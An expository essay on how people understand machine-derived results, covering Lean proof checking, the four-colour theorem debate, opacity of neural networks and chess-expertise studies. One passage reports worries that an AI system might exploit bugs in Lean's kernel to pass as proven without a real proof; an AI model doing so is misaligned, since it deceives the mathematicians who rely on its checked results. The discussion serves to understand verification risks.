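# How people come to understand results computed by machines, and how human intuition and machine computation work together

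## What it means to understand a result that a machine produced

Philosophers, mathematicians, psychologists and chess players all ask how people come to understand what machines compute. Computers now produce proofs, game moves, predictions and judgements that are correct, or better than any person's, and that nobody reached unaided. Such an output is a machine-derived result. Anyone who receives one has to decide whether to rely on it, and then whether there is anything to learn from it beyond the answer itself. These are separate questions, because a person can be certain that a result is correct without knowing why.

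### The sum of the odd numbers

An example from school arithmetic shows this. Adding up the odd numbers from 1 gives the totals 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. These are the first five squares, so it looks as if the first n odd numbers always add up to n².

Suppose a computer tests the first million cases of a rule, and the rule holds in every one. This is good evidence for the rule but doesn't prove it, because the rule covers infinitely many cases. For example, the claim "n is smaller than 1,000,001" is true for every whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 but false for 1,000,001.

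A proof by induction shows that the first n odd numbers add up to n² for every n. For n = 1 the sum is 1, which is 1². If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the rule also holds for n + 1. It therefore holds for 2, then for 3, and so on. Anyone who knows school algebra can check each line, and so can a program, and if every line is correct, the result is certain for every n. But a reader can check every line and still not see what odd numbers have to do with squares. The proof only confirms the formula n², which somebody had to guess first.

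Suppose we start with a single square tile. Adding three tiles in an L-shape around two of its sides makes a 2-by-2 square, and adding five around that makes a 3-by-3 square. An L around an n-by-n square takes n tiles along one side, n along the other and one for the corner, which makes 2n + 1, the next odd number. Each odd number of tiles turns one square into the next larger one, which is why adding the odd numbers in order, starting from 1, always gives a square.

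Someone who has seen this can use it to find results that the million-case check does not suggest. The odd numbers from 101 to 199 form a 100-by-100 square with a 50-by-50 square missing from its corner, so they add up to 10,000 − 2,500 = 7,500. The idea also works in three dimensions. The layers that enlarge a cube contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 blocks, so those numbers must add up to cubes.

The picture has its own weakness, since it shows only a few layers and works as a proof only for a viewer who sees that the next layer will always fit. Some readers see the L-shape as soon as they read "n² + 2n + 1", so the algebra explains as much to them as the tiles do. Whether an argument explains anything therefore depends at least partly on the reader, although its validity does not.

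### Terms

Verification means establishing that a result is correct, whether or not anyone sees why. Checking the induction proof line by line is verification. Understanding means grasping why a result holds, well enough to explain it, adapt it and use it in new cases. One can test for understanding by asking the person for the sum from 101 to 199.

Mathematicians traditionally expect a proof to provide both certainty and understanding. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, in which mathematicians set out the values they want to preserve, says that proofs offer the highest degree of certainty and also impart understanding. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) follows the mathematician William Thurston in emphasizing understanding, because mathematics depends on creating and communicating it, and formal arguments alone do not achieve that.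 On Thurston's view, a correct proof that nobody can explain is unfinished, though it may satisfy someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true. In November 2026, for example, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified an AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day of its release, but left the explanation of its ideas to future work (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

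Intuition is fast judgement based on recognising familiar patterns. A person who has seen 1, 4, 9, 16 often enough recognises the squares at a glance. Calculation is working through possibilities step by step, in the head or by machine. In the example, the guess came from intuition and was tested by calculation. Intuition can be right without understanding, since a person who spots the squares may not know why they turn up. It can also be wrong, and the feeling of recognition is much the same either way.

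A process is opaque when a person cannot follow its relevant steps, even if its output is reliable. Opacity comes in degrees. Each addition in the million-case check is clear, but nobody is going to read a million of them, so the check is slightly opaque. Other processes are more opaque because they contain no steps that a person would recognise as reasons. Which of these obstacles people face depends on the kind of machine.

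### Where machine results come from

Exhaustive search lists every case and works out the answer for each. It only works when the number of cases is finite, so it could not settle the odd-number rule. There are finitely many chess positions with only a few pieces on the board, and an endgame database (also called a tablebase) records the outcome and the best moves for each one. If the program that built the table was correct, its entries are exact, but they don't include reasons. A player can look up a winning position, follow the recommended moves to the end and confirm that they win, and still not know a rule that would cover a slightly different position.

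A trained neural network works differently. It is a long chain of arithmetic operations governed by adjustable numbers, called weights, of which there may be billions. During training, a program repeatedly feeds in examples, compares the network's output with the desired one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A network trained on pairs of n and the matching total would come to give roughly correct answers for values of n like those in its training, but its answers for much larger n could be wrong. It need not contain a formula that anyone could read off, because what it has learned is spread across all its weights. Its typical output is a judgement, such as how promising a chess position is or how likely a scan is to show a tumour, and people have to assess its reliability from its track record. From the outside, this looks more like intuition than calculation, but the resemblance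 doesn't show whether a network and an expert reach their judgements in the same way.

A language model is also a neural network, trained largely to predict the next fragment of text, so its inner workings are just as opaque. Its output differs, because it can respond to a mathematical problem with a written argument that a reader can check without knowing how the model arrived at it. But the argument may be false even if it reads well, and it may be far too long to read even if it is correct. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that many AI-powered proofs are already too big for people to digest.

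Real systems mix these types. The strongest chess programs search through millions of continuations and use a trained network to judge the positions they reach. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* describes a case in which AI found correlations between mathematical structures but did not write the proof, and another in which a system wrote programs that construct mathematical objects. How much work is left for the person depends on whether they receive a table entry, a number or a written argument.

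### What a proof assistant checks

When a machine's output is a mathematical argument, people can also use a machine to verify it. This requires a formal proof, written in a language that lets a small program check every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that such a check goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory a person could do it by hand, but in practice the number of steps requires a computer.

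The software for this job is called a proof assistant. The one most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura developed at Microsoft and introduced in 2013. Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he uses it mainly for its library, Mathlib. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, and a new proof can use any of them without proving the theorems again.

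To put the odd-number rule into Lean, a person (or a language model) writes a definition of the running total, a statement that this total equals n² for every natural number n, and a proof. The proof may use shortcuts, such as a single command that stands for all the algebra behind n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². Lean then works in two layers, which the Spanish technology site Xataka describes in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*. A large program, the elaborator, expands the shortcuts into a long chain of elementary steps, and a small program, the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules.

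This split makes the arrangement trustworthy. If a bug in the elaborator produces a bad chain, the kernel should reject it, so most of the trust rests on the kernel, which is small. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the books balance without knowing anything about the business. The kernel's approval also doesn't explain the proof, just as an auditor's signature doesn't teach anyone the business. The proof's author can be unreliable without weakening the check. A language model works statistically and may produce a false step that looks plausible, but the kernel follows its rules literally and should reject it.

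All of this assumes that the kernel itself has no bugs, and in 2026 people had some reason to doubt this. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs, which led to a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug to avoid producing a real proof, but Breitner had not seen one do so unless explicitly asked. The usual precaution is to export the proof and run it through several independently written checkers, in the hope that they do not share a bug. Breitner himself wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof of its correctness.

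A check can also mislead in simpler ways. Lean users can type "sorry" in place of a proof they have not finished. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, the tick marks that signal success appear beside a theorem even when an earlier result it depends on contains a "sorry". To detect this, users can have Lean print the theorem's axioms, which are the statements it assumes without proof. Three standard axioms are harmless, but an unfinished proof appears as an additional one.

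The largest gap is that no kernel can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. A kernel establishes only that a proof proves the statement as written. Someone who mistyped the odd-number rule so that it covered only n = 1 would get the same tick marks. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a less artificial example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The two lines of Lean he writes for this look right, and Lean accepts them as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

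Anyone who tried to prove the statement would quickly discover that slip. A more worrying error is a formal statement that is true but easier to prove than the intended one. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its AI, Aristotle, had solved problem 124 on the list of open questions that Paul Erdős left behind, with a proof that had passed a proof checker. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* recounts that the problem had two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. Terence Tao traced the confusion to Erdős, who had left out an important hypothesis in two of three papers. Without that hypothesis, the problem follows from a known result. The proof was correct, but the version it solved, though Erdős had written it down, was probably not the one he meant to pose.

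According to Xena, around 38 of the 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. Reading a formal statement can also take work. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depended on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib did not yet contain, and a mistake in any of them could change what the statement means.

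A person has to read the statement, preferably someone other than the author of the proof. The Lean Language Reference includes unreviewed AI output among the proofs that deserve suspicion. For such proofs, it recommends writing the intended statement in a separate, trusted file and using a tool to check that the proof establishes exactly that statement. The manual lists human error in the trusted file as a remaining risk. It is better still if experts write the statement before any proof exists, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) did for the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

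### Three questions, and what could answer them

Digestion is the work of turning a machine's correct result into human understanding, in the form of ideas that other people can explain, teach and reuse. Philosophical argument can clarify whether a checked result counts as knowledge for someone who does not understand it, but it cannot measure how often digestion succeeds. Case histories from mathematics and chess can show that digestion has happened and how, but they are a poor guide to how often, since people mostly write up the striking cases. Teaching experiments come closest to testing understanding as defined above, because researchers can extract something from a machine, teach it to people and test them on problems they have not seen. Records of play cover many more people over much longer periods and can show whether players' moves improved after a stronger program appeared. On their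 own, these records cannot distinguish players who have grasped an idea from those who have memorised the moves.

The main evidence on what intuition still contributes alongside calculation comes from laboratory studies. Psychologists give experts and novices the same problems, often under time pressure, and measure what they notice and how far ahead they calculate. These studies are well controlled, but their tasks are short and tidy compared with the work that experts do for a living.

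Whether combining a person with a machine helps depends on the comparison. Augmentation means that the person does better with the machine than alone, and synergy means that the pair also does better than the machine alone. If a doctor gets 70 diagnoses in 100 right, a program gets 90, and the doctor using the program gets 85, there is a large augmentation but no synergy, and the patients would have been better off with the program alone. Controlled trials can measure both quantities if they also test the machine by itself, but each trial captures one machine at one moment. Long-run observation can follow a partnership as the machine improves, and can detect deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided skill after relying on a machine. Without a comparison group, though, it is hard to tell what caused the change.

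## Philosophical arguments: is a checked result knowledge if nobody understands it?

Philosophers began to argue about this in the late 1970s over the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. It must contain at least one of more than a thousand particular arrangements of regions, but then it can be shrunk to a smaller map that also needs five colours. This is a contradiction, so no map needs five colours. Mathematicians can follow this plan, but testing all the arrangements by hand would take far too much work, and Appel and Haken accepted that nobody could check the proof without a computer.

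### Tymoczko's argument

Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argued that accepting this proof changed what mathematics is. He relied on an old distinction between a priori knowledge, which rests on reasoning alone, and empirical (or a posteriori) knowledge, which rests at least partly on observation. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument roughly like this:

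1. A traditional proof convinces mathematicians, a person can survey it, and somebody could in principle write it out formally.
2. The four-colour proof convinces mathematicians and somebody could formalise it, but no person can survey it, because checking the computer's part would take more than a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians fill this gap by trusting the computer, and their trust rests on empirical facts about machines and programs.
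4. So mathematicians know the theorem only a posteriori, and by accepting it they have changed the meaning of "proof".

If this is right, mathematicians have to give up the beliefs that they know all their theorems a priori and that mathematics never relies on experiments. Tymoczko thought they should also stop claiming a certainty that no natural science can match.

Tymoczko's argument depends on the word "survey", which he used loosely. Secco and Pereira point out that he sometimes meant taking in a whole proof at a glance and sometimes checking it step by step. They separate the two with a distinction from Bassler's *The surveyability of mathematical proof*. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why those steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof is globally surveyable, but part of it is not locally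 surveyable. A proof can have both properties and still not give understanding, and the induction proof about odd numbers is an example.

The claim about certainty is the easiest part of the argument to reject, because people do not check long proofs very reliably. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, note that the probability of an error grows exponentially as an argument gets longer. Suppose each step has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a mistake that the reader misses. A proof of 100 steps then has about a 90% chance of being free of such mistakes, but a proof of 1,000 steps has only about a 37% chance. Appel recalled that at an early talk on the theorem, people over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while people under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct.

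The philosopher Dag Prawitz accepted only half of Tymoczko's conclusion. He agreed that anyone who relies on a computer in this way knows the theorem only a posteriori. But he thought a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's. This seems right, and it means that empirical knowledge of a theorem need not be doubtful.

### Was the computer anything new?

Paul Teller (1980), in *Computer Proof*, replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. People need to survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but it doesn't have to be surveyable to be a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that I can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and Teller saw no reason to treat a computer differently if it uses the same methods. A hidden error would mean that there was no proof at all, so worrying about one doesn't show that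 the computer has produced a new kind of proof.

Teller rebuts the claim that the meaning of "proof" has changed. But he doesn't explain how anyone knows that the computer produced a proof, so he doesn't refute Tymoczko's point about empirical knowledge.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker responded to that point in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), arguing that calculation has always had an empirical element. Someone who adds up a long column of figures on paper has to believe that they made no slips, and that the number at the bottom is the number they think it is. Both beliefs are about particular marks on paper. So if relying on a computer makes mathematics empirical, it was already empirical long before the computer proof of 1976.

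This argument rejects the claim of novelty but accepts most of the conclusion. It may also prove too much, since even someone who reads a two-line proof relies on their eyes and on remembering the first line when they get to the second. If that is enough to make knowledge empirical, it is hard to see what would count as a priori, and we can no longer use the distinction between the two to say anything about computers.

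Swart (1980) went to the other extreme and proposed regarding all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them. But "a priori" describes how somebody knows something, and someone who believes a theorem only because a friend dreamt it doesn't know it, a priori or otherwise. Swart did see that something needed explaining, and he introduced a category between conjecture and theorem.

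Stuart Shanker (1987) drew a harsher conclusion than Tymoczko. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, he held that proofs and experiments are different in kind, so a procedure nobody can survey isn't a new sort of proof. On his view, Appel and Haken found an empirical solution to the four-colour problem, and there is no four-colour theorem.

Secco and Pereira answer him in Wittgenstein's own terms. Appel and Haken described the operations that the computer performed, and such a description can also serve as a rule that anyone could follow by hand, however tedious that would be. Someone who follows a rule is calculating, not experimenting. Secco and Pereira also discuss a contrast drawn by Shelley Stillwell, which I find more persuasive than the rest of this exchange because it fits what people do. An experiment may still be the same experiment if repeating it gives a different result, and the difference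 may be informative. But when a program gives a different answer on a second run, people look for a bug rather than conclude that the theorem has changed.

The use of a computer is also a poor guide to whether evidence is inductive. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, accepts that machines now amplify human reasoning but denies that this makes mathematics empirical. He points out that extensive numerical calculations suggested the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. Those calculations left infinitely many cases open, as did the million-case check of the odd-number rule, whereas Appel and Haken's computer left none open if it worked properly.

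### Burge on memory, testimony and computers

Tyler Burge (1998), in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*, argued that mathematicians' knowledge does not become empirical just because they trust the computer. He began with memory. A mathematician in the middle of a proof may remember that she proved a lemma (a smaller result that the main proof uses) that morning, and use it without first testing her memory. She infers the lemma from the reasoning she remembers, not from the fact that she remembers it. If she inferred it from that fact, as Duede and Davey (2024) remark in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, mathematical papers would have to be full of claims about their authors' memories.

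Two technical ideas support this. One is the distinction between justification, where a person can cite reasons for a belief, and entitlement, where a person may hold a belief without being able to cite any. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's essays, *Cognition through Understanding*, treats this distinction as perhaps the most important single move in them. The other idea is that memory is "purely preservative". Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* explains that, on Burge's view, memory adds nothing to the case for a belief and only keeps it available for later use.

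Burge then extended the idea to testimony. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) describes his view that when someone tells me something, I am entitled by default to rely on my understanding of the words and on the speaker's rationality. These entitlements are a priori, but evidence can defeat them. For example, I lose them if I learn that the speaker was joking.

Burge considers a computer that carries out our reasoning for us to be the same type of resource. Appel and Haken could in principle say at any moment which case the computer was examining and what it was doing with it, and they would have done the same thing themselves, only much more slowly. They were therefore entitled to accept the output as long as they had no reason to think the machine was faulty. Reading a temperature off a thermometer is different because it goes beyond reasoning.

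One objection is that engineers had to test the computer before anyone trusted it, which seems to be exactly the empirical support Tymoczko had in mind. Duede and Davey, who side with Burge, reply that the tests show that the device can do our reasoning, but the reasoning itself justifies the theorem. One can make this distinction, but it is slight, because few people would feel entitled to trust the machine's output if nobody had ever tested it.

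The more serious problem is that memory preserves a justification the person once had. The mathematician did prove the lemma that morning. With ordinary testimony, someone at the start of the chain usually worked out the result. But nobody ever went through all of the computer's cases, so there was no human justification to preserve. Burge has to say that a machine can produce justification as well as pass it on, provided that it reasons as we would. I think this is the main point on which he and Tymoczko disagree.

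In practice they would do much the same things, such as rerun the program and look for bugs. But Burge made the entitlement depend on people knowing what the computer is doing, which matters for newer machines. He imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has been right often enough, we have good inductive grounds to believe the next claim, but not the entitlement we have to accept the result from Appel and Haken's computer.

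Srinivasa Ramanujan's work is a similar case from history. He reached many results by an intuition that his colleagues could not fully reconstruct. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, recalls that G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood spent years supplying proofs for his claims, because mathematicians did not accept intuition alone, however striking, as sufficient grounds.

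### Opaque machines and transparent checkers

In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) defined opacity relative to a person and a time. He called a process opaque to someone at a given time if they do not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge. He called it essentially opaque if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements. A process that is opaque to every human might therefore be clear to some other mind.

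The word "relevant" leaves room for disagreement. Appel and Haken's computation was opaque to them if every operation counts as relevant, but not if knowing the procedure is enough. Duede and Davey take the second view and explain it with a distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. A system is algorithmically transparent if people know and understand the rules it follows, and structurally transparent if they can see how its code carries out those rules. Appel and Haken's program was both, even though nobody could read through everything it did.

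The procedure for training a neural network is clear, and students in a first machine learning course often program it themselves, but people generally cannot say what rule the trained network follows.

Duede and Davey test the difference with a thought experiment that simplifies the four-colour proof to colouring 1,834 graphs (networks of dots and lines, where each dot stands for a region). The real program tested whether arrangements were reducible, but this doesn't affect the argument. Suppose that a neural network has learned from examples to tell which graphs need only four colours, and that it has never been wrong. It now classifies all 1,834 as needing only four. Like people listening to Burge's genius, we have strong inductive grounds to believe the theorem, but we can't say that the machine did our reasoning for us, because nobody knows what it did.

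Now suppose the network flags one graph as a counterexample. If a person can confirm this by hand, we know the theorem is false, and the network's opacity no longer matters. Duede and Davey give a real example. Researchers used a language model to write programs that construct "cap sets", collections of points that avoid a certain pattern. In dimension 8 they found one with 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Mathematicians could check the set directly without knowing how the model had produced the program.

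What if the output is a proof too long for any person to check? Duede and Davey argue that a transparent proof checker solves the problem:

1. An opaque machine stores what it presents as a proof, in a formal language.
2. A checker goes through the proof just as a person would, and its users can say in principle which inference it is checking and by which rule.
3. If it reports no errors, its users know a priori that a correct proof exists, for the same reason that Appel and Haken knew their result.
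4. If a correct proof exists, the theorem is true, so they know the theorem a priori too.

This applies even if no human could ever read the proof or understand how the machine found it. Similarly, a draft *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) argues that the way to make the four-colour proof more convincing is to use computers more. It proposes a single run of a program, together with a proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs yes. A proof checker could check that proof too.

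The dispute about Burge also applies to the third step. Anyone who thinks that trust in Appel and Haken's computer was empirical will say the same about trust in Lean's kernel. The argument also assumes that the formal statement means what its users take it to mean. The kernel bugs of 2026 are the type of evidence that can defeat an entitlement, at least until independent checkers agree.

If those conditions are met, it is hard to deny that a checked result is knowledge. Tymoczko never denied that people know the four-colour theorem. He and Burge disagreed about what kind of knowledge it is, but neither claimed that knowing the theorem requires understanding why it is true.

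### What a checked proof can lack

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston interpreted the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem as a sign that people wanted to understand the proof, in addition to knowing that the theorem is true. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the correctness of its proof. He proposed that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that theorems and proofs matter as means to this.

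Thurston's main evidence was his own career. Early on he proved a series of strong results about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, but he wrote them up in a dense style that few people could absorb. Within a few years most mathematicians had left the field, and some told their students to stay away because they thought Thurston was solving all its important problems. Thurston thought interesting questions remained. When he later worked on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he worked much harder to explain the background and the ways of thinking behind his results, and a large community grew around them.

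This is one person's account of two episodes, and people leave fields for many reasons. But it counts against the idea that more theorems always mean more mathematics, because here a burst of correct theorems was followed by less activity.

Yehuda Rav made a related argument in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), using a thought experiment that Enayat (2026) retells in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*. Rav imagined PYTHIAGORA, a machine that can decide any properly stated mathematical problem, though he knew logicians had shown that no such machine can exist. A mathematician could use it to find out which statements are true, but she would lack everything else that proofs contain, such as methods, constructions and links to other problems. Rav thought it obvious that mathematicians would need more than PYTHIAGORA, which implies that they want more than to know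 which statements are true.

None of this is specific to computers. Swart pointed out that if the four-colour proof fails to explain its theorem, so does every proof that works through a list of cases, even ones short enough to do mentally. Computers make much longer lists possible, and they make it easier to stop looking for an explanation once the list is finished.

### How to tell whether someone understands

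Philosophers of science have offered a test for understanding, which Thurston did not. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2005) proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of the gas in a sealed box as moving molecules can see without a formula that heating it will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Someone who has seen the L-shaped layers of tiles can judge sums of odd numbers in the same way.

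The criterion connects understanding with intuition, since it requires a quick qualitative judgement. It also depends on the person's skills, so a theory can be intelligible to one group and not to another. Most people who use a trained network don't meet the criterion, because they can only find out what the network will do by running it. But a chess player who has spent years with a program may guess which move it will prefer. By this criterion, the program has become somewhat intelligible to that player, even though its weights are still unreadable. The criterion captures at most part of understanding, because being able to guess the program's move doesn't explain why the move is good.

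In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan (2022) argued that philosophers worry too much about the complexity of networks. She thinks the main obstacle for scientists who use a model to understand something in the world is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. The link is strong for a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions, because doctors already have plenty of evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous. The link is weak for a network meant to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Its developers connected its success to a theory about prenatal hormones, but it may have picked up on grooming or pose. We can therefore learn much more from the first network, even though the two are about equally opaque.

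Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that our poor understanding of networks does limit what we can understand with them. The skin example seems to support both sides. Background research makes it reasonable to think the network responds to real signs of cancer, but a doctor who wants to know which signs, and why they matter, cannot learn this from the classification.

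Sullivan had the empirical sciences in mind, and her view is hard to extend to mathematics. A checked formal proof leaves almost no uncertainty about whether it supports its theorem, yet people may learn nothing from it except that the theorem is true. Here the obstacle to understanding does seem to be the proof's length and complexity.

### Illusions of understanding

People can also be wrong about whether they understand something. Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett (2024) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* that AI tools make scientists vulnerable to three such errors.

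- **The illusion of explanatory depth** is the belief that one understands something better than one does. A biologist whose software predicts the shapes of proteins very accurately might come to feel that she knows why proteins fold as they do.
- **The illusion of exploratory breadth** is the belief that one is considering every testable hypothesis, when one is only considering those that the tools can test. A psychologist who replaces human participants with a language model can study what people would write in answer to a question, and may forget about behaviour that never gets written down.
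- **The illusion of objectivity** is the belief that a tool has no standpoint, or represents all of them. A funding agency might treat a model's ranking of grant proposals as neutral, although the model learned from texts and decisions that favoured some kinds of research over others.

The first of these matters most for machine-derived results. Messeri and Crockett draw on psychological research in which people rated their understanding of everyday devices, tried to explain how the devices work, and then lowered their ratings. A mathematician could easily overestimate their understanding of a theorem that Lean has checked, because Lean's check justifies confidence that the theorem is true and they could mistake that confidence for a grasp of the proof.

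Those experiments make the worry plausible, but Messeri and Crockett did not measure how common these illusions are among scientists who use AI, or whether they are more common than among scientists who use textbooks. Readers of an ordinary printed proof can also feel that they understand it when they don't.

### If proofs become cheap

The earlier arguments took the aims of mathematicians as fixed. Akshay Venkatesh, a number theorist and Fields medallist, questioned this in *Some Thoughts on Automation and Mathematical Research* (2024). He imagined a machine as good at proving theorems as the best programs are at board games, and asked how mathematicians would then decide which results matter. Their criteria might change, because mathematicians tend to admire a theorem more if many good people have failed to prove it, and those failures stop being informative once a machine can prove the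 theorem overnight.

Venkatesh also co-wrote *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026), which sums up the concern as "means reshape ends". If machines can handle only some types of problem, mathematicians may drift towards those problems without deciding that they are the important ones. The article grew out of a workshop in Leiden in September 2025, where participants disagreed about what they stood to lose. Some looked forward to handing over the tedious parts of writing proofs, while others suspected that these parts contain something essential to the craft.

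Gangloff is less worried about proofs losing their value. He suggests that proofs became so important because they were the only way to check intuitions on a large scale. If machines can do the checking, the scarce thing is good judgement about whose intuition to trust and which ideas are worth formalising. He expects value to move towards inventing new concepts, which he thinks current systems can't do. He presents that as a conjecture based on results so far, and it is the part of his argument most likely to become outdated.

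Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, opposes all use of AI in mathematics, and his argument is the most direct challenge to the idea of digestion. He takes from Thurston the point that mathematicians value the practice of mathematics for its own sake. He says a paper certifies that its author came to understand something completely. He argues that writing is an irreplaceable step towards that understanding, so a paper that nobody had to write certifies nothing, and reading it closely afterwards is no substitute. He compares mathematicians who pass on AI-written explanations of AI-written proofs to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, and who may well win a game without contributing anything to it.

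The weak point is the claim that writing is irreplaceable. Weinreich supports it by asking his readers whether they best understand the papers they have refereed or the ones they have written. Most would surely say the ones they have written, but they also spent far more time on those. Students regularly come to understand theorems that other people proved centuries ago. Weinreich also proposes that journals should let any mathematician who shows an authoritative understanding of a paper become its co-owner, even after publication. This would make sense only if people can reach such an understanding of work they did not write. The chess novice would also look less like a messenger if he could explain the moves and use the same ideas in his next game.

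The disagreement therefore depends on how often people who study a machine's proof come away with ideas for the next theorem, and whether they would have learned more by struggling with the problem themselves. These are questions of fact, and philosophical argument can't settle them, though it can distinguish having such ideas from knowing that a theorem is true. Thurston drew on two episodes from his own career, and Weinreich relies on a question he puts to his readers.

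## Laboratory studies of how experts use intuition and calculation

Whether people can learn ideas from a machine depends partly on how experts think, which psychologists have studied in chess since the 1940s. Chess suits this research because players have ratings based on their results and computers can now grade every move.

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess players of different strengths think aloud while they chose a move. He found almost no differences in how they searched. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that masters considered about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps even fewer. But masters mostly considered good moves, while weaker players spent a lot of time working out the consequences of bad ones.

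Gobet (2003), in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, recalls de Groot's remark that world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Gobet adds that de Groot's weaker players were still experts, which may be why their searches looked so similar to those of the stronger players. Other data suggest that stronger players look somewhat further ahead on average.

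### What players remember after five seconds

De Groot found a much larger difference when he tested memory. He showed players a position from a master game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces on the right squares, and players below master level scored much lower.

William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test with a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner. On the first attempt at middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the Class A player eight and the beginner four. The master complained that some positions looked unreasonable or came in the middle of an exchange, so Chase and Simon tried nine calmer positions from a book of chess puzzles. The scores rose to 81%, 49% and 33%. When they scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared,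 and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

A better memory in general would have helped the master with the random boards too, so the explanation has to involve his knowledge of chess. Letters work the same way. Most English speakers can remember CATDOGSUN after a glance because it is only three words to them, but TNSGCAUDO, which has the same letters, is much harder. Chase and Simon used the word "chunk" for a familiar group of pieces that a player remembers as one item. In their theory, a master's short-term memory holds no more chunks than anyone else's, but each chunk contains more pieces.

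They used timing to find where one chunk ended and the next began. In a second task, players copied a position that stayed in view, glancing at it as often as they liked. Players usually placed the pieces from a single glance less than two seconds apart, and these pieces tended to defend each other, stand side by side or share a colour. When players rebuilt a position from memory, pieces placed in quick succession were related in the same ways, while pieces placed more than two seconds apart were usually only weakly related. By this measure, 60 of the master's 77 chunks belonged to three familiar types: chains of pawns, castled kings with the pieces around them, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

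If everyone's short-term memory is about the same size, all three players should have recalled the same number of chunks, but they did not. The master's chunks were larger at first (his first averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 and 2.4 for the other two players), but he also recalled more of them per position (7.7, against 5.7 and 5.3). He may have filled some gaps by working out where pieces usually stand. De Groot had noticed that anyone who simply set up a typical master position would get more than 44% of the pieces right. The test therefore measures knowledge of chess as well as memory. The study also had only one player at each level, which is weak evidence for a general theory.

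In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled the results of many studies and found that experts remember random positions slightly better than novices. Chase and Simon could easily have missed such a small difference because they tested only three players. The difference helps to decide between two explanations of the master's memory. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* explains that a master who remembered positions only by high-level labels, such as the name of an opening, would have no advantage on a random board. But random placement leaves a few small familiar groups by chance, and experts can use those. The finding therefore contradicts Chase and Simon's report about random boards but supports their theory of chunks.

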